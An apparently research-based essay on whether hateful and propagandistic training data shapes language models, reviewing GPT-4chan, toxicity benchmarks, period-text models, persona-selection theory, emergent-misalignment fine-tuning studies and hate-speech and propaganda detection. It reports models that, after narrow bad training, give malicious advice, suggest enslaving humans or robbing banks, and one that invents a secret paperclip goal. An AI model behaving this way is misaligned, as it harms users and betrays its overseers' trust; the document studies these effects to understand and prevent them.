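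GPT-4chan imitated its training text very successfully. All the text in its last stage of training came from one 4chan board, and its bots replied to threads on that board, so predicting the text well meant writing hatefully. The case shows that enough training on hateful text can make hate a model's default, which is a change of disposition. We can't tell from it what a small share of such text does in a mixed collection.

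Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Gradient replied that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning might have raised the score simply by making the answers more random. The result is therefore no evidence that the model picked up the board's general distrust in a useful way.

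Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested this more systematically in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They cut 100,000 sentences from English web text in half and had five base models each continue the first half, the prompt, 25 times. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API scored it 0.5 or higher. The models produced at least one toxic continuation for 82% to 90% of the toxic prompts, and even for 44% to 60% of the non-toxic ones.

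These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers deliberately oversampled toxic sentences. Half of the original sentences were toxic, and many harmless openings had offensive endings. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, attributes the fairly high toxicity of human continuations of mild prompts to this sampling. It also found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. A model that predicted the sentences accurately would do badly on this test, so the main result is compatible with pure imitation.

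Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, either toxic or non-toxic. This is stronger evidence because they changed the training data and then measured the effect. The table gives the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
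| After more training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| After more training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Without a prompt, the model has no cue to follow, so its output reflects its default. If the attempts are independent, 0.33 means that about 1.6% of the original model's attempts were toxic, close to the 4.3% of toxic documents that the researchers found in GPT-2's training data. Further training on toxic text raised the rate to about 10%, and further training on non-toxic text lowered it to about 0.4%. The default therefore moved with the data in both directions, as expected if exposure shapes a model. However, the researchers measured only toxicity, and a base model has no assistant whose conduct could change.

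### Models trained only on old text

The argument from refutations depends on the training data containing both a prejudice and the case against it. This is largely untrue of models that historians and computer scientists have recently trained only on text from before a certain date. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918 and trained three base models on them from scratch, the largest with 349 million parameters. Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitism. The collection presumably also includes writers who objected, but it contains nothing written after the Holocaust, apart from a small amount of later text that slipped through the filters.

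When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a standard phrase of the time, the 107-million-parameter model wrote a newspaper column around a hostile stereotype of Jewish innkeepers. The largest model imitated a demographic study and made up population figures that contradicted each other within a few lines. Kocur points out that the prompt named the topic, so these samples show only that a user can elicit such text.

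Kocur therefore also had the largest model continue 2,577 prompts from passages that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations (320) mentioned one. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which suggests a rate of roughly 1% of all continuations, with a very wide margin of error. Prejudice is also difficult to judge. When five current language models applied Kocur's written criterion to much the same set of continuations, the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%.

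This is weak evidence that the models adopted the prejudice. It does appear without a cue, but rarely, and Kocur did not measure how often it appears in comparable passages of the original newspapers. The models are also tiny by current standards. Anyone who thinks understanding protects a model can fairly object that a model that gives inconsistent population figures doesn't understand much.

Larger period models exist in English, and some of them can hold a conversation. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues warn that it reflects the culture and values of those texts and can offend users, but they don't measure how often it does. A test of its attitudes would also be hard to interpret, because modern influences entered its training. They used old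 etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach the base model to converse, then had Anthropic's model Claude rate its answers, which they concede shaped its behaviour anachronistically. Some later history, including the division of Germany, had also leaked in.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid modern influence during fine-tuning. Every answer in their fine-tuning data uses only words from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of function words. An assistant made this way would suit a test using the pupil's question or the official's request for rationing rules, because any decency in its answers would have to come almost entirely from the period's writing.

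### The voice that answers

The main reply to the exposure view is that a base model reproduces many voices without adopting any of them. It can learn to continue both a bigoted leaflet and a historian's rebuttal without taking on the views of either. On this account, GPT-4chan had only one voice left to reproduce, and the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts led models to reproduce the voices of the people who wrote the original sentences.

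The reply is right about imitation, but a model must still answer when the prompt doesn't settle which voice to use. In effect, it averages over the possible voices, weighting each by its probability given the prompt, just as a good predictor averages over an author's possible aims.

A strong cue, such as the ministry's letterhead, puts nearly all the weight on one voice. With a weak cue, the weights stay close to each voice's share of the training data. Post-training shifts the weights towards a helpful and fair assistant, but it can't cover every subject. On subjects it didn't cover, the model relies on what it learned earlier, its pretraining prior. A model that hasn't adopted a particular voice still has these weights, which come from exposure to the training data.

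Suppose post-training never covered rationing, and 80% of the rationing rules in the collection treat all households alike while 20% single out the minority (the numbers are invented). If an official asks for draft rules and gives no further hint, a model that samples in proportion to these shares will write discriminatory rules about one time in five. If the developer instead sets the model to always choose the most probable version, it will never write them at these shares, but it will write them every time if the discriminatory share rises above half.

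The Polish models show this behaviour with a harmless feature, spelling. Polish print before 1918 used two endings for words like *komisja* (commission), the modern *-cja* and an older *-cya*. With neutral prompts, Kocur's largest model used the modern ending 27% of the time, close to the 33% in comparable text from the collection. After four passages with only the older ending, it used the modern one 3% of the time. So the model followed the spelling in the prompt when that gave a clear cue, and otherwise roughly reproduced the mixture in its data.

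Two base models trained on modern Polish were less flexible. They used the modern ending more than 95% of the time, even under a heading for a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling. With the same four passages, they still used it 45% and 77% of the time. So a habit that dominates the training data can persist despite a fairly strong cue against it. But spelling isn't an attitude, and these models had probably seen little of the old spelling.

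Kocur's largest model was also asked about things its data didn't cover. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It fell back on the nearest thing in its period without expressing doubt. If models treat moral questions the same way, a model trained without later writing about a persecuted group would answer a new question about that group with the period's assumptions.

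A defender of the many-voices reply can accept all this and still expect good behaviour, because most writing isn't hateful. Only 2% to 4% of the documents in the two web collections that Gehman and colleagues examined were toxic. Exposure to humane text shapes a model too, so a default made from the other 96% or more might be quite decent. Widespread assumptions then become a greater concern than extreme texts. Violent tracts are rare and have a distinctive style, whereas a belief that some group is less honest or less capable can appear throughout recipes, court reports and encyclopaedias in ordinary language. Such a belief therefore affects the default more, and a toxicity classifier would miss most of it. Researchers can pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of hateful text, such as 4chan posts, to measure how the default changes as the share grows.

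## The view that the role of a text in training decides

All sides accept that training on a ministry's propaganda leaflet makes a model better at predicting such leaflets, but they disagree about how it affects the assistant. On the third view, a harmful text changes the assistant only to the extent that it is evidence of what the assistant is like. A leaflet in the pretraining data is evidence about ministries, but if a post-training example shows the assistant repeating the leaflet's accusation as its own answer to a pupil, that is evidence about the assistant.

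Marks and colleagues set this view out at length as the persona selection model, and credit the underlying idea to several earlier writers. They compare a base model to an author with many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves. Training on a prompt x and an answer y should therefore make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in reply to x.

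### Each example as evidence

Bayes' rule makes the idea precise. Suppose the assistant has one of two characters, hateful or decent, and the probability that it is hateful starts at 0.02 (all numbers in this example are invented). In one training example, a user asks for a caption for a photograph of a bakery and the assistant answers with a hateful slogan. The hateful character would do this with probability 0.2 and the decent one with probability 0.001.

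p(hateful | slogan) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98) ≈ 0.80

A single example raises the probability of the hateful character from 2% to about 80%, because that character is 200 times as likely to produce the slogan. If the user were instead a curator who needs a piece of wartime propaganda for a museum label, both characters would have a 30% chance of supplying the slogan.

p(hateful | slogan) = (0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.02

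The assistant has written the same words, but the probability hasn't changed. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing the bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

A leaflet in the pretraining data resembles the museum label. The ministry would have printed it whatever the assistant's character, so the two likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.02. Training on the leaflet should therefore barely affect the answer to the pupil, provided the model distinguishes the ministry from the assistant. The main difference from the argument that understanding protects a model is that the model doesn't have to disapprove of the leaflet.

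Exposure still matters on this view, in two ways. First, the starting probability of 0.02 comes from the pretraining data, so a collection with more hateful writers may give the assistant a worse start. Second, some pretraining texts are about AI assistants, which makes them direct evidence about what an assistant is like. The descriptions of Pangolin, the invented chatbot that answers in German, worked in this way. In another case, Marks and colleagues began a reply on behalf of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this. An old pamphlet against a minority doesn't mention AI, so it should have less influence of this kind than a story about a murderous computer.

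Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities they describe range from a language model that has goals of its own and merely plays the assistant to a simulation engine in which only the simulated characters have goals. They think the strictest version of their view, on which fine-tuning is roughly Bayesian updating over a fixed set of characters, is "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. They also think that much longer post-training could make the account less accurate, though they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025.

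One of their experiments casts doubt on the strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would be asked for a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the message, the corresponding base model was typically close to even. Sonnet 4.5 was writing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected a different voice. The effect was benign in this case, but it means that post-training doesn't keep the voices perfectly separate, so traits might also pass from other voices to the assistant.

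### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for this view comes from training a model on insecure code rather than hate speech. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes recommended enslaving humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

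In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers led to malicious or unethical replies, but no set of correct answers did. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

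The persona account explains these results fairly easily. A person who gives dangerous car advice, or slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code, is more likely than most to be malicious, so each example raises the probability of a malicious assistant. The account also predicts that the effect will disappear when the prompt supplies an innocent reason for the answer, and Marks and colleagues report that it does. If the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code, the request plays the same role as the museum label, and training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Developers can use this in a technique called inoculation prompting.

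Harmless training data can have similar effects. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. Anyone who uses those names probably lived in the 19th century, so the training examples led the model to answer as if it were from that time too. Such training might also give an assistant some of the period's opinions, although the example concerns only a fact.

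Other results fit the strict Bayesian version less well. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it further on secure ones. About 120 secure answers removed nearly all the misalignment, and correct health advice worked almost as quickly. If a secure answer counts in favour of a decent assistant about as much as an insecure one counts against it, 120 of them shouldn't outweigh 6,000. Recent examples apparently count for much more than they should under strict Bayesian updating. If so, a few bad examples are less worrying early in post-training than at the end.

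### The toxic persona inside the model

If pretraining supplies the characters, there should be traces of them inside a model before anyone misaligns it. Wang and colleagues looked for these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each one corresponds to something a person would recognise. They trained theirs on the base version of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and it had 2.1 million features. Their method had four steps:

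1. Run the original model and the misaligned one on the same prompts, and measure how much each feature's activity increased.
2. Take the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned model's activity to see whether it removes it. This is activation steering.
4. Read the texts that activate the most effective features.

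Ten features stood out, and Wang and colleagues named the strongest one "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Among the models they examined, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, which makes sense because sarcastic people also give terrible advice.

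The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. One of the top web passages is a transcript of captured wartime airmen joking about firing on houses. Another reports on an annual award for sexist remarks by public figures. Neither is propaganda, and the award report presumably quotes the remarks to shame the speakers. So a model can apparently learn a nasty character from texts that only mention what such people say, including texts that condemn it. Removing original propaganda from a collection full of history books would still leave many quotations from propagandists.

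These characters form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 snapshots from the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They had the model at each snapshot continue stories about a man named Alex, described as either intending to cause harm or harmless. They took the average difference in internal activity between the two cases as the direction for "evil". A usable direction existed after 0.22% of pretraining, the earliest point at which the model wrote well enough for the method to work. Directions from very early snapshots could still make the post-trained assistant behave badly. Post-training made the assistant harder to steer in this way, mainly at the stage where it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

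This supports the claim that post-training selects among characters without erasing the others. It is weaker evidence about what an assistant will do unprompted, because in these experiments a researcher intervenes to push the model towards evil. The evidence also concerns only a general wish to harm people. Someone who believes the story about the warehouse but would never hurt anybody has a different character, and nobody in these studies looked for a feature that corresponds to it.

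*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a parallel result for good characters. Its models were trained on texts about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, while models trained without those texts scored 49.3%. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training had tied the persona to the assistant. On the persona account, propaganda in the pretraining data should likewise have little effect on the assistant until something in post-training links the assistant to it.

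### Documents against question-and-answer pairs

None of this shows what happens when a model trains on nasty text that people wrote for other people. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that. The study used four open models that had already been through post-training: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion).

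The researchers first produced emergent misalignment in the usual way. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, all written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. After training on good answers about the same subjects, the models gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time.

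Next, Vetter and colleagues searched for the responsible features, much as Wang and colleagues had done. Of the 126 candidates they tried across the four models, 25 caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. In Gemma 3, a feature for harmful "jailbreak" personas, which users invoke to get round a model's restrictions, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Some of the other features are closer to propaganda. The strongest one in Llama, labelled "Propagandistic Praise", produced misaligned answers almost 25% of the time, and one in Gemma 2 produced the rhetoric of mass mobilisation. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The labels need some caution, since they come from automatic descriptions and the researchers chose by hand which ones looked relevant.

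To find out where the features might have come from, they ran a million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining data through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each feature. They used this collection as a stand-in because the developers of the four models haven't published their own data. The top pages included profiles of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and many blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. Features for sarcasm activated on mocking pages about almost any topic.

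In the decisive experiment, the researchers then trained models on such pages. For each of three features, including the mobilisation feature in Gemma 2, they took the 50,000 top pages and filtered them for quality and for misaligned content. They had Llama write a user request that each page could answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. They made two training sets from these pairs. For the first, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the page but preserved its content, tone and meaning, so the assistant's answer was still essentially a human document. For the second, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration and wrote a new request and a new answer. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models at the highest learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

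| Training data (1,000 pairs) | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human documents, cleaned up | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| New pairs based on the same documents | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |

Training on the human documents mostly made the models incoherent, while training on the newly written pairs misaligned them but left them coherent. Pairs based on one model's documents could also misalign another model. Gemma 2 reached a misalignment rate of 10.83%, the highest in this part of the study, after training on pairs based on Gemma 3's documents. Training on raw pages, each given as the answer to "Tell me about this", produced even worse results than training on the cleaned ones, and the models often wrote something like a web page instead of an answer.

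This result fits the persona account less well than it first appears to. The account predicts that the same villainy will be harmless in a document and harmful in an assistant's answer, but here the human documents were also in the assistant's answers. Both training sets consisted of requests and replies, so the experiment didn't compare plain documents with question-and-answer pairs. If everything said in the assistant's voice is strong evidence about the assistant, a thousand sinister blog posts in its answers should have had a larger effect.

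The persona account could explain the difference. Llama wrote each request to fit an existing page, so a villain's profile was probably paired with a request for that profile. The answer would then present the views as the villain's, whereas the newly written answers may have sounded much more like an assistant with sinister opinions of its own. Vetter and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suggest something similar, that the new pairs point to a bad character already learned in pretraining and attach it to the assistant's role.

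Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the two training sets differ in more than one respect. The new answers are structured like an assistant's replies, and a language model wrote them. Either difference could be responsible for the result. Having people write answers in the style of an assistant would separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave that experiment to others. They also note that, as far as they know, every demonstration of emergent misalignment so far has used either text from a language model or training by reward.

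The content of the pages matters too. The researchers built pairs in the same way from random pages. With these pairs, 3.96% of Gemma 3's answers and 3.75% of Gemma 2's were misaligned, compared with 10.42% and 6.25% for the sinister pages. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the sinister pages as with the random ones. So the style of the answers accounts for part of the effect, and the villains account for much of the rest.

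### How firm the result about human documents is

The evidence that human documents don't cause misalignment is weaker than the table suggests. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, and 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent after training on human documents at the highest learning rate. About 8.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 7.5% after training on the new pairs. For Gemma 3, the figures were 6.7% and 11.5%, so the new pairs were still clearly worse. At the lowest learning rate, however, Gemma 3 gave slightly more misaligned answers after training on the human documents (2.50%) than on the new pairs (2.08%).

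Two other results make it unlikely that the documents' villainy had much effect. Models trained on random human documents also gave few misaligned answers and many incoherent ones, so the misaligned answers may come from the models' general breakdown. When Gemma 2 was trained gently on only 500 of the sinister documents, it stayed mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers 0.42% of the time. The experiment found no sign that human-written villainy corrupts an assistant, but it can't rule this out, because its method damages a model before much corruption could show.

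Wang and colleagues had run into the same problem a year earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, including 6,000 insecure functions from public code and 5,039 poor solutions to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent, often within five to ten training steps. When the researchers counted only models with little incoherence, misalignment stayed below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature hardly responded. Bad human data also gave only slightly worse results than good human data, and not consistently.

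The insecure functions are hard for the persona account to explain, because insecure code from a language model had caused broad misalignment in the same kind of test. One explanation is that decent programmers often make mistakes, so a real bug is weak evidence about its author's character, whereas the holes in the original experiment were deliberate. If that is right, a sincere bigot's essay and a calculated piece of incitement could also affect an assistant differently, even if both make the same accusation. Another possible explanation is that the cap on incoherence left only models that had barely trained on the human data.

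Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly reword some of the human answers, often almost imperceptibly. Models trained on the reworded versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. Wording from a language model therefore doesn't cause misalignment by itself. It probably makes training less disruptive, so the model can learn the lesson in the examples, good or bad. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human text, especially text that is more clearly malicious than buggy code.

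For hate speech and propaganda, the larger gaps are in the training and the test questions. Villain profiles and opinion blogs overlap only partly with propaganda. The eight test questions look for general malice, such as a wish to rule the world, so a model that had come to believe that a minority hoards flour could still give acceptable answers to all eight. Vetter and colleagues also trained finished assistants, whereas an actual leaflet would enter during pretraining, mixed in with billions of other documents. They say that the direct test would be to add such documents during pretraining or remove them, but that this was beyond their computing budget.

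### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain much of the same evidence without appealing to characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which fades with distance from the training data. They measured the distance between two prompts by how differently the model represents them before any harmful training. Then they trained six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 real questions from users. Answers tended to be more "evil" when the question was closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness.

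Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation by comparing these models with ordinary models given a system prompt telling them to be evil. The prompted models were evil regardless of distance. If harmful training simply switched the assistant to an evil character, they argue, the trained models should behave the same way. They also found that the direction for misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one in a model trained on insecure code. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse.

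This pattern counts against the idea of a single switch that changes the assistant everywhere at once, but it doesn't refute weaker forms of the persona account. An explicit instruction to be evil is an overwhelming cue, whereas training may only make an evil character somewhat more likely, so the prompt would still affect which character answers. Also, GPT-5.4 assigned the scores, and they correlated with human ratings at only 0.6.

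The distance between training data and test questions may also explain what Vetter and colleagues found. Li and colleagues rewrote their training data in a different format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code that returns it, and this cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Both studies used ordinary chat questions as tests, and newly written question-and-answer pairs are presumably closer to chat than a request that ends in a web page. On this reading, the human documents had little effect because they were too far from the questions, and the assistant's supposed character played no part. Nobody has measured how far those documents are from the questions.

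Where to look for adoption of propaganda depends on which explanation is right. On the persona account, an assistant that has taken on the ministry's character should show it on many subjects, so a broad set of questions would catch it. If distance matters instead, the damage would be concentrated in answers about the minority, shortages and rationing, and the assistant could pass a general safety test but still write discriminatory rules for the official.

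### Persona-model collapse

On the persona account, the model keeps its characters distinct while training changes which of them answers. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages the characters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then played 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and filled in a 30-item questionnaire about moral values 10 times as each person.

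After training on insecure code, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings for 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before the training and 48% after training on secure code. The characters also became less consistent. A measure of the stability of each character's repeated answers fell by 75% on average. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't become worse at everything.

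One finding by Costa and Vicente counts against the idea that training on insecure code simply shifts a model towards playing a villain. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness fell. If insecure training had selected a villain, those ratings should also have fallen in the models trained on insecure code, but they stayed high when no role was requested. Costa and Vicente also found that, in one of the Qwen models, the representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer dimensions after insecure training. At the last layer, the measure of this variety was about 10% below the original. Averaged over all the layers, though, insecure training reduced it by only about half a percentage point more than secure training did.

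Much of the damage isn't specific to harmful data. The stability of repeated answers fell by 60% even after training on secure code, so only about 15 percentage points of the drop are due to the insecure code. In one of the Qwen models, secure training harmed coherence on open-ended questions slightly more than insecure training did, so secure training is a poor control for that model. Costa and Vicente say that collapse can happen alongside a shift in the assistant's character, so their explanation adds to the persona account more than it replaces it.

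Their hypothesis still matters for propaganda, because the third view gives reason not to worry about the leaflet only as long as the model keeps the ministry and the assistant separate. Costa and Vicente suggest that when the assistant's role repeatedly contains harmful content, the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and harmful things may merge. If they do, a modest amount of bad post-training could weaken the separation that had kept a large amount of propaganda in the pretraining data from affecting the assistant. Researchers could test this by giving the same insecure-code training to two models, one with propaganda in its pretraining data and one without, and then asking both the pupil's question.

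## How well models recognise hate speech and propaganda

The argument that understanding protects a model depends on the model recognising what a hateful text is and what it is for. The persona account also depends on recognition, because a model must be able to distinguish a ministry's voice from the assistant's to keep them separate. Researchers usually test recognition by asking a model to classify texts that people have labelled and counting how often its answers match the labels.

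Two quantities matter in such tests. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the hateful texts that it catches. Most studies combine them in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. One that catches everything but is wrong in half of its alarms scores 0.67.

### Overt and subtle hate speech

Models do fairly well on overt hate speech. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, used six language models to generate texts about 34 groups and labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand as hateful or not. The labellers agreed closely (0.846, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best of eight existing detectors, a model trained on tweets, reached an F1 of 0.864. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, later used OpenAI's general-purpose model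 GPT-5-mini to classify the same texts, and it scored 0.865.

GPT-5-mini classified 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score ranged from about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people to 0.96 for texts about Christians.

Some of GPT-5-mini's errors were on texts that people also find hard to label. It disagreed with the human labels most often (29%) on texts by OPT, an older model, and the labellers had also disagreed most about those. But it also got 17% of GPT-4's texts wrong, although the labellers had been almost unanimous about them. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and partly blamed it for a drop in Perspective API's accuracy on harmless texts from 0.815 to 0.463. GPT-5-mini may also have mistaken swearing for hate speech, but less often.

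If detectors rely on crude words, a better test takes those words away. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, did this by working backwards from real hateful posts. They extracted each post's conclusion, then had language models search for two reasonable-sounding statements that would lead a reader to it. Applied to the ministry's leaflet about the bread shortage, the method might give:

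1. Shared value: people who hoard food in a shortage harm the city.
2. Claim: the minority's families have full cellars.
3. Unstated premise: those families harm the city.
4. Unstated rule: whoever harms the city should leave it.
5. Unstated conclusion: the minority should leave the city.

Only the value and the claim appear in the finished text. Su and colleagues also made two harder versions of each text, one with a coded reference in place of the group's name and one rewritten as a social media post full of disclaimers and hints. The table gives the percentage of texts that each system recognised as hateful. The last row comes from a separate check of 500 cases, in which three annotators judged whether a reader could infer the hostile view.

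| | Original posts | Value and claim only | Coded group name | Disclaimers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B, a safety filter | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Annotators | not measured | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The drop is steep, but some of it is due to the texts themselves. Annotators could infer the hostility in only 64% of the subtlest versions, so GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is closer to human performance than it looks. The comparison is rough because the annotators were also checking the reasoning behind each text, which may have helped them. Su and colleagues also counted only missed hate in these scores. A system that called every text hateful would get 100%, so some of the high scores may come from a general tendency to label texts hateful.

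To find out why models fail, Su and colleagues added the unstated premise to the prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then recognised 92.4% of the subtlest texts, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that models can recognise hate speech but often don't reconstruct the missing steps of an argument. That may be right, but the added premise is an openly hostile remark about a group, so a detector that only reacts to hostile sentences would also have improved. In either case, the model had failed to supply the step itself, and the argument from understanding requires that ability. Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee that ability. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that often reasons first, caught 10.7% of the subtlest texts.

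*xList-Hate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that language models often differ markedly on whether the same content is hate speech, and that their answers change depending on which parts of a definition the prompt includes. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with one set of labellers who used one definition.

### Naming propaganda techniques

Much of the research on propaganda detection still uses a collection of news articles from a 2020 competition. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) defined propaganda as expression deliberately designed to influence people towards predetermined ends, but they had annotators label 14 techniques, such as loaded language, appeals to fear and flag-waving, rather than purpose. They included only techniques that a reader can judge from the text alone. They left out card stacking, the one-sided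 selection of facts, because spotting it would mean comparing several sources.

Six professional annotators marked 8,981 passages in 536 articles, and 44 teams submitted systems. The best system for finding the passages had an F1 of 0.52. The best system for naming the technique in a passage already marked as propaganda scored 0.62. It did well on loaded language (0.77) but poorly on causal oversimplification (0.23), which includes scapegoating, the technique the ministry's leaflet relies on.

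Recent language models have not clearly improved on this. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) gave models whole articles from the same collection and asked which of the 14 techniques each one used. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.64. It found 78% of the techniques present, but only 54% of those it named were there. It scored 0.94 on loaded language, though that technique is so common that always answering yes would presumably score well too. It scored 0.46 on oversimplification and 0.18 on bandwagon appeals, which urge people to join in because everyone else has.

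Creanga and colleagues present 0.64 as a new record, but their models, unlike those in the 2020 task, didn't have to say which passage used which technique. Scores are much lower when models have to do this. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2025) tested whether models could find individual instances of six techniques in much the same articles. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored at most 0.14 there, but 0.50 in the study by Creanga and colleagues. So a model may detect that an article contains an appeal to fear without being able to locate it. Jose and Greenstadt's best result was 0.16, by GPT-4, against 0.67 for a specialised system from 2020. The real gap is probably smaller, because the older system's scores seem to come from the easier task of labelling passages that people had already marked.

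People also find this task hard. Jose and Greenstadt report that when annotators first labelled the articles independently, their agreement was only 0.24 to 0.28, largely because each missed instances that they accepted in later discussion. Agreement between individual annotators and the final labels averaged 0.6. Some of the models' apparent false alarms may therefore be real propaganda that the annotators overlooked.

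Models also do poorly in other languages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques. Its F1 score, averaged over the techniques, was 0.24 across nine languages. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), general-purpose models scored about 0.2 to 0.35 at identifying broad persuasion strategies in single sentences.

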